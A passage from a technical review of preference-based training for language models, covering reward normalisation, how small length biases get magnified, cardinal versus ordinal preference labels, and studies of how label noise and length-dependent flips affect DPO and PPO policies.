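| Worst | −1.07 | −1.04 | −1.41 |
| Middle | −0.27 | −0.31 | 0.58 |
| Best | 1.34 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

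Guessing on ties hardly matters after normalisation. But when half the raters always guess, the largest gap shrinks enough to move the middle answer from below average to above average. Training then makes that answer more likely instead of less, even though the three answers are still in the correct order.

Normalisation can also magnify a small bias. If four answers are equally good and the reward model gives the longest one a small bonus, its normalised reward is 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the bonus is 1.10 or 0.01. Differences in quality outweigh a tiny bonus when they exist, but when the answers are equally good, length becomes the whole training signal. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the effect of a small bonus small.

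### When a better answer to one prompt costs another

A developer who knows the correct ranking of responses to every prompt still doesn't know which prompts matter most. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100. Model B writes slightly better prose on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A is far more valuable.

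No algorithm can always find the best available model from ordinal data, meaning labels that record only which answer to a prompt is better. Suppose two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Only two models are available, and each is better on a different prompt, so the developers prefer different models. Both would collect identical labels, so the algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model.

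The proof concerns a single developer's preferences, so it doesn't cover disagreement between raters. Those preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and independent, which together mean that a model's value is the sum of its answers' values, weighted by how often it writes them. The proof also needs a limit on which models are available, because a model that could give the best answer to every prompt would never need to trade one prompt against another. In practice, limited capacity and the need to stay near the starting model both prevent a model from doing this.

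Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start. They read this as evidence of trade-offs between prompts, but overfitting could also explain it. A higher loss on one pair also doesn't show that the policy's own answer to that prompt got worse.

The theorem treats each label as a fixed verdict, so it leaves out the information about how much better one answer is that the Bradley-Terry model draws from disagreement between raters. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that developers can rely on this information, because most pairs get only one label and raters can be unanimous about trivial and serious improvements alike. Comparing answers across prompts would settle only some trade-offs. For example, if the worse answer to prompt 1 ranks below the worse answer to prompt 2, and the better answer to prompt 1 ranks below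 the better answer to prompt 2, either improvement could be larger.

Their solution is to collect cardinal judgments, which record how much better an answer is on a common scale. Raters say how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and the reward model learns to match that amount w:

loss = (Δ − w)²

The amounts of money are hypothetical, and the researchers divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation so that someone who names large sums doesn't count for more. Five raters produced a dataset of more than 25,000 judgments and said that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing between the answers. In one pair with a high normalised value of 6.34, the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers were accurate, but one was more formal and informative.

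Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with a cardinal version in three experiments. In the first, raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. The cardinal version favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. This is direct evidence that information about how strongly people prefer one response to another helps with trade-offs, at least in a very small setting.

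The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated labels. Cardinal labels gave the exact difference between two responses in a known reward, and ordinal labels gave only which response had the higher reward. The model trained on cardinal labels reached a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after 14,000. Real raters can't supply such exact differences, so this result is closer to a best case.

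The third experiment used the human judgments:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal version gains on important differences and loses on style, which fits the theory. The evidence that it writes better answers overall is weak. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but on 500 prompts a difference of 2.1 points could easily be chance. The two versions also use different loss functions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. In the earlier HelpSteer2 experiment, three ways of using preference strength produced policies that were indistinguishable on Arena-Hard.

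### Experiments that change the labels and test the policy

Random label errors can make the trained policy worse, as well as shrink the gaps between rewards. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped 30% of the labels at random, trained a reward model on the resulting labels, and used it to train a policy with PPO. That policy's win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for a policy trained with the clean labels.

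The policy moved further from its starting model, and its quality fell late in training. If the flips had only shrunk the rewards, the policy should have stayed closer. The reward model probably learned accidental patterns from the wrong labels, although any rescaling of rewards during training could also have contributed. Random flips would leave the order of the rewards intact with unlimited data, but this reward model was trained on two passes through a finite dataset.

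The damage depends on the training method. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate only from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win.

They also trained reward models on different halves of the original helpfulness data. The half whose loss varied most during training included many pairs that people found hard to tell apart. A policy trained with the reward model from that half won 25.3% of comparisons and lost 47.4%, while one trained with the reward model from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. This suggests that forced choices between close answers can harm the policy. But that half may also have contained ordinary labelling mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ties.

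The closest matched test of directional errors measures reward accuracy instead of the policy's answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped the same share of labels either at random or depending on length, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model's implied reward ranked two answers correctly.

| Labels flipped | At random | Depending on length |
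|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels based on length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, was 58.8% accurate with 40% random flips but only 44.9% accurate, worse than guessing, when the flips depended on length.

Accuracy isn't a reliable substitute for testing the policy. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding label noise slightly raised one method's accuracy on held-out comparisons but lowered its policy's win rate. Correcting for noise can also make a policy worse when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a win rate of 55.0% for ordinary DPO on clean labels and 35.3% for its own noise-resistant version, which overtook ordinary DPO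 only as noise increased. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tested policies after swapping 5% to 30% of labels, and its correction did best at every level. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) used numerical scores and found that small random errors barely affected the policy, while larger ones did progressively more harm. All of these errors were random, so the results don't measure how much a consistent preference for length or position would change a policy.

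Much of the work on directional bias tests only the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* reduced a reward model's reliance on length and formatting by giving some training pairs more weight than others. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer did. Overall accuracy barely changed. These results come from reward-model benchmarks, so they don't show whether a policy trained with the new reward would write shorter or better answers.

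Cai, Shejole, Hosseini and their colleagues also didn't measure a trained language model's answers in their earlier tests of corrections for position effects and rater consistency.
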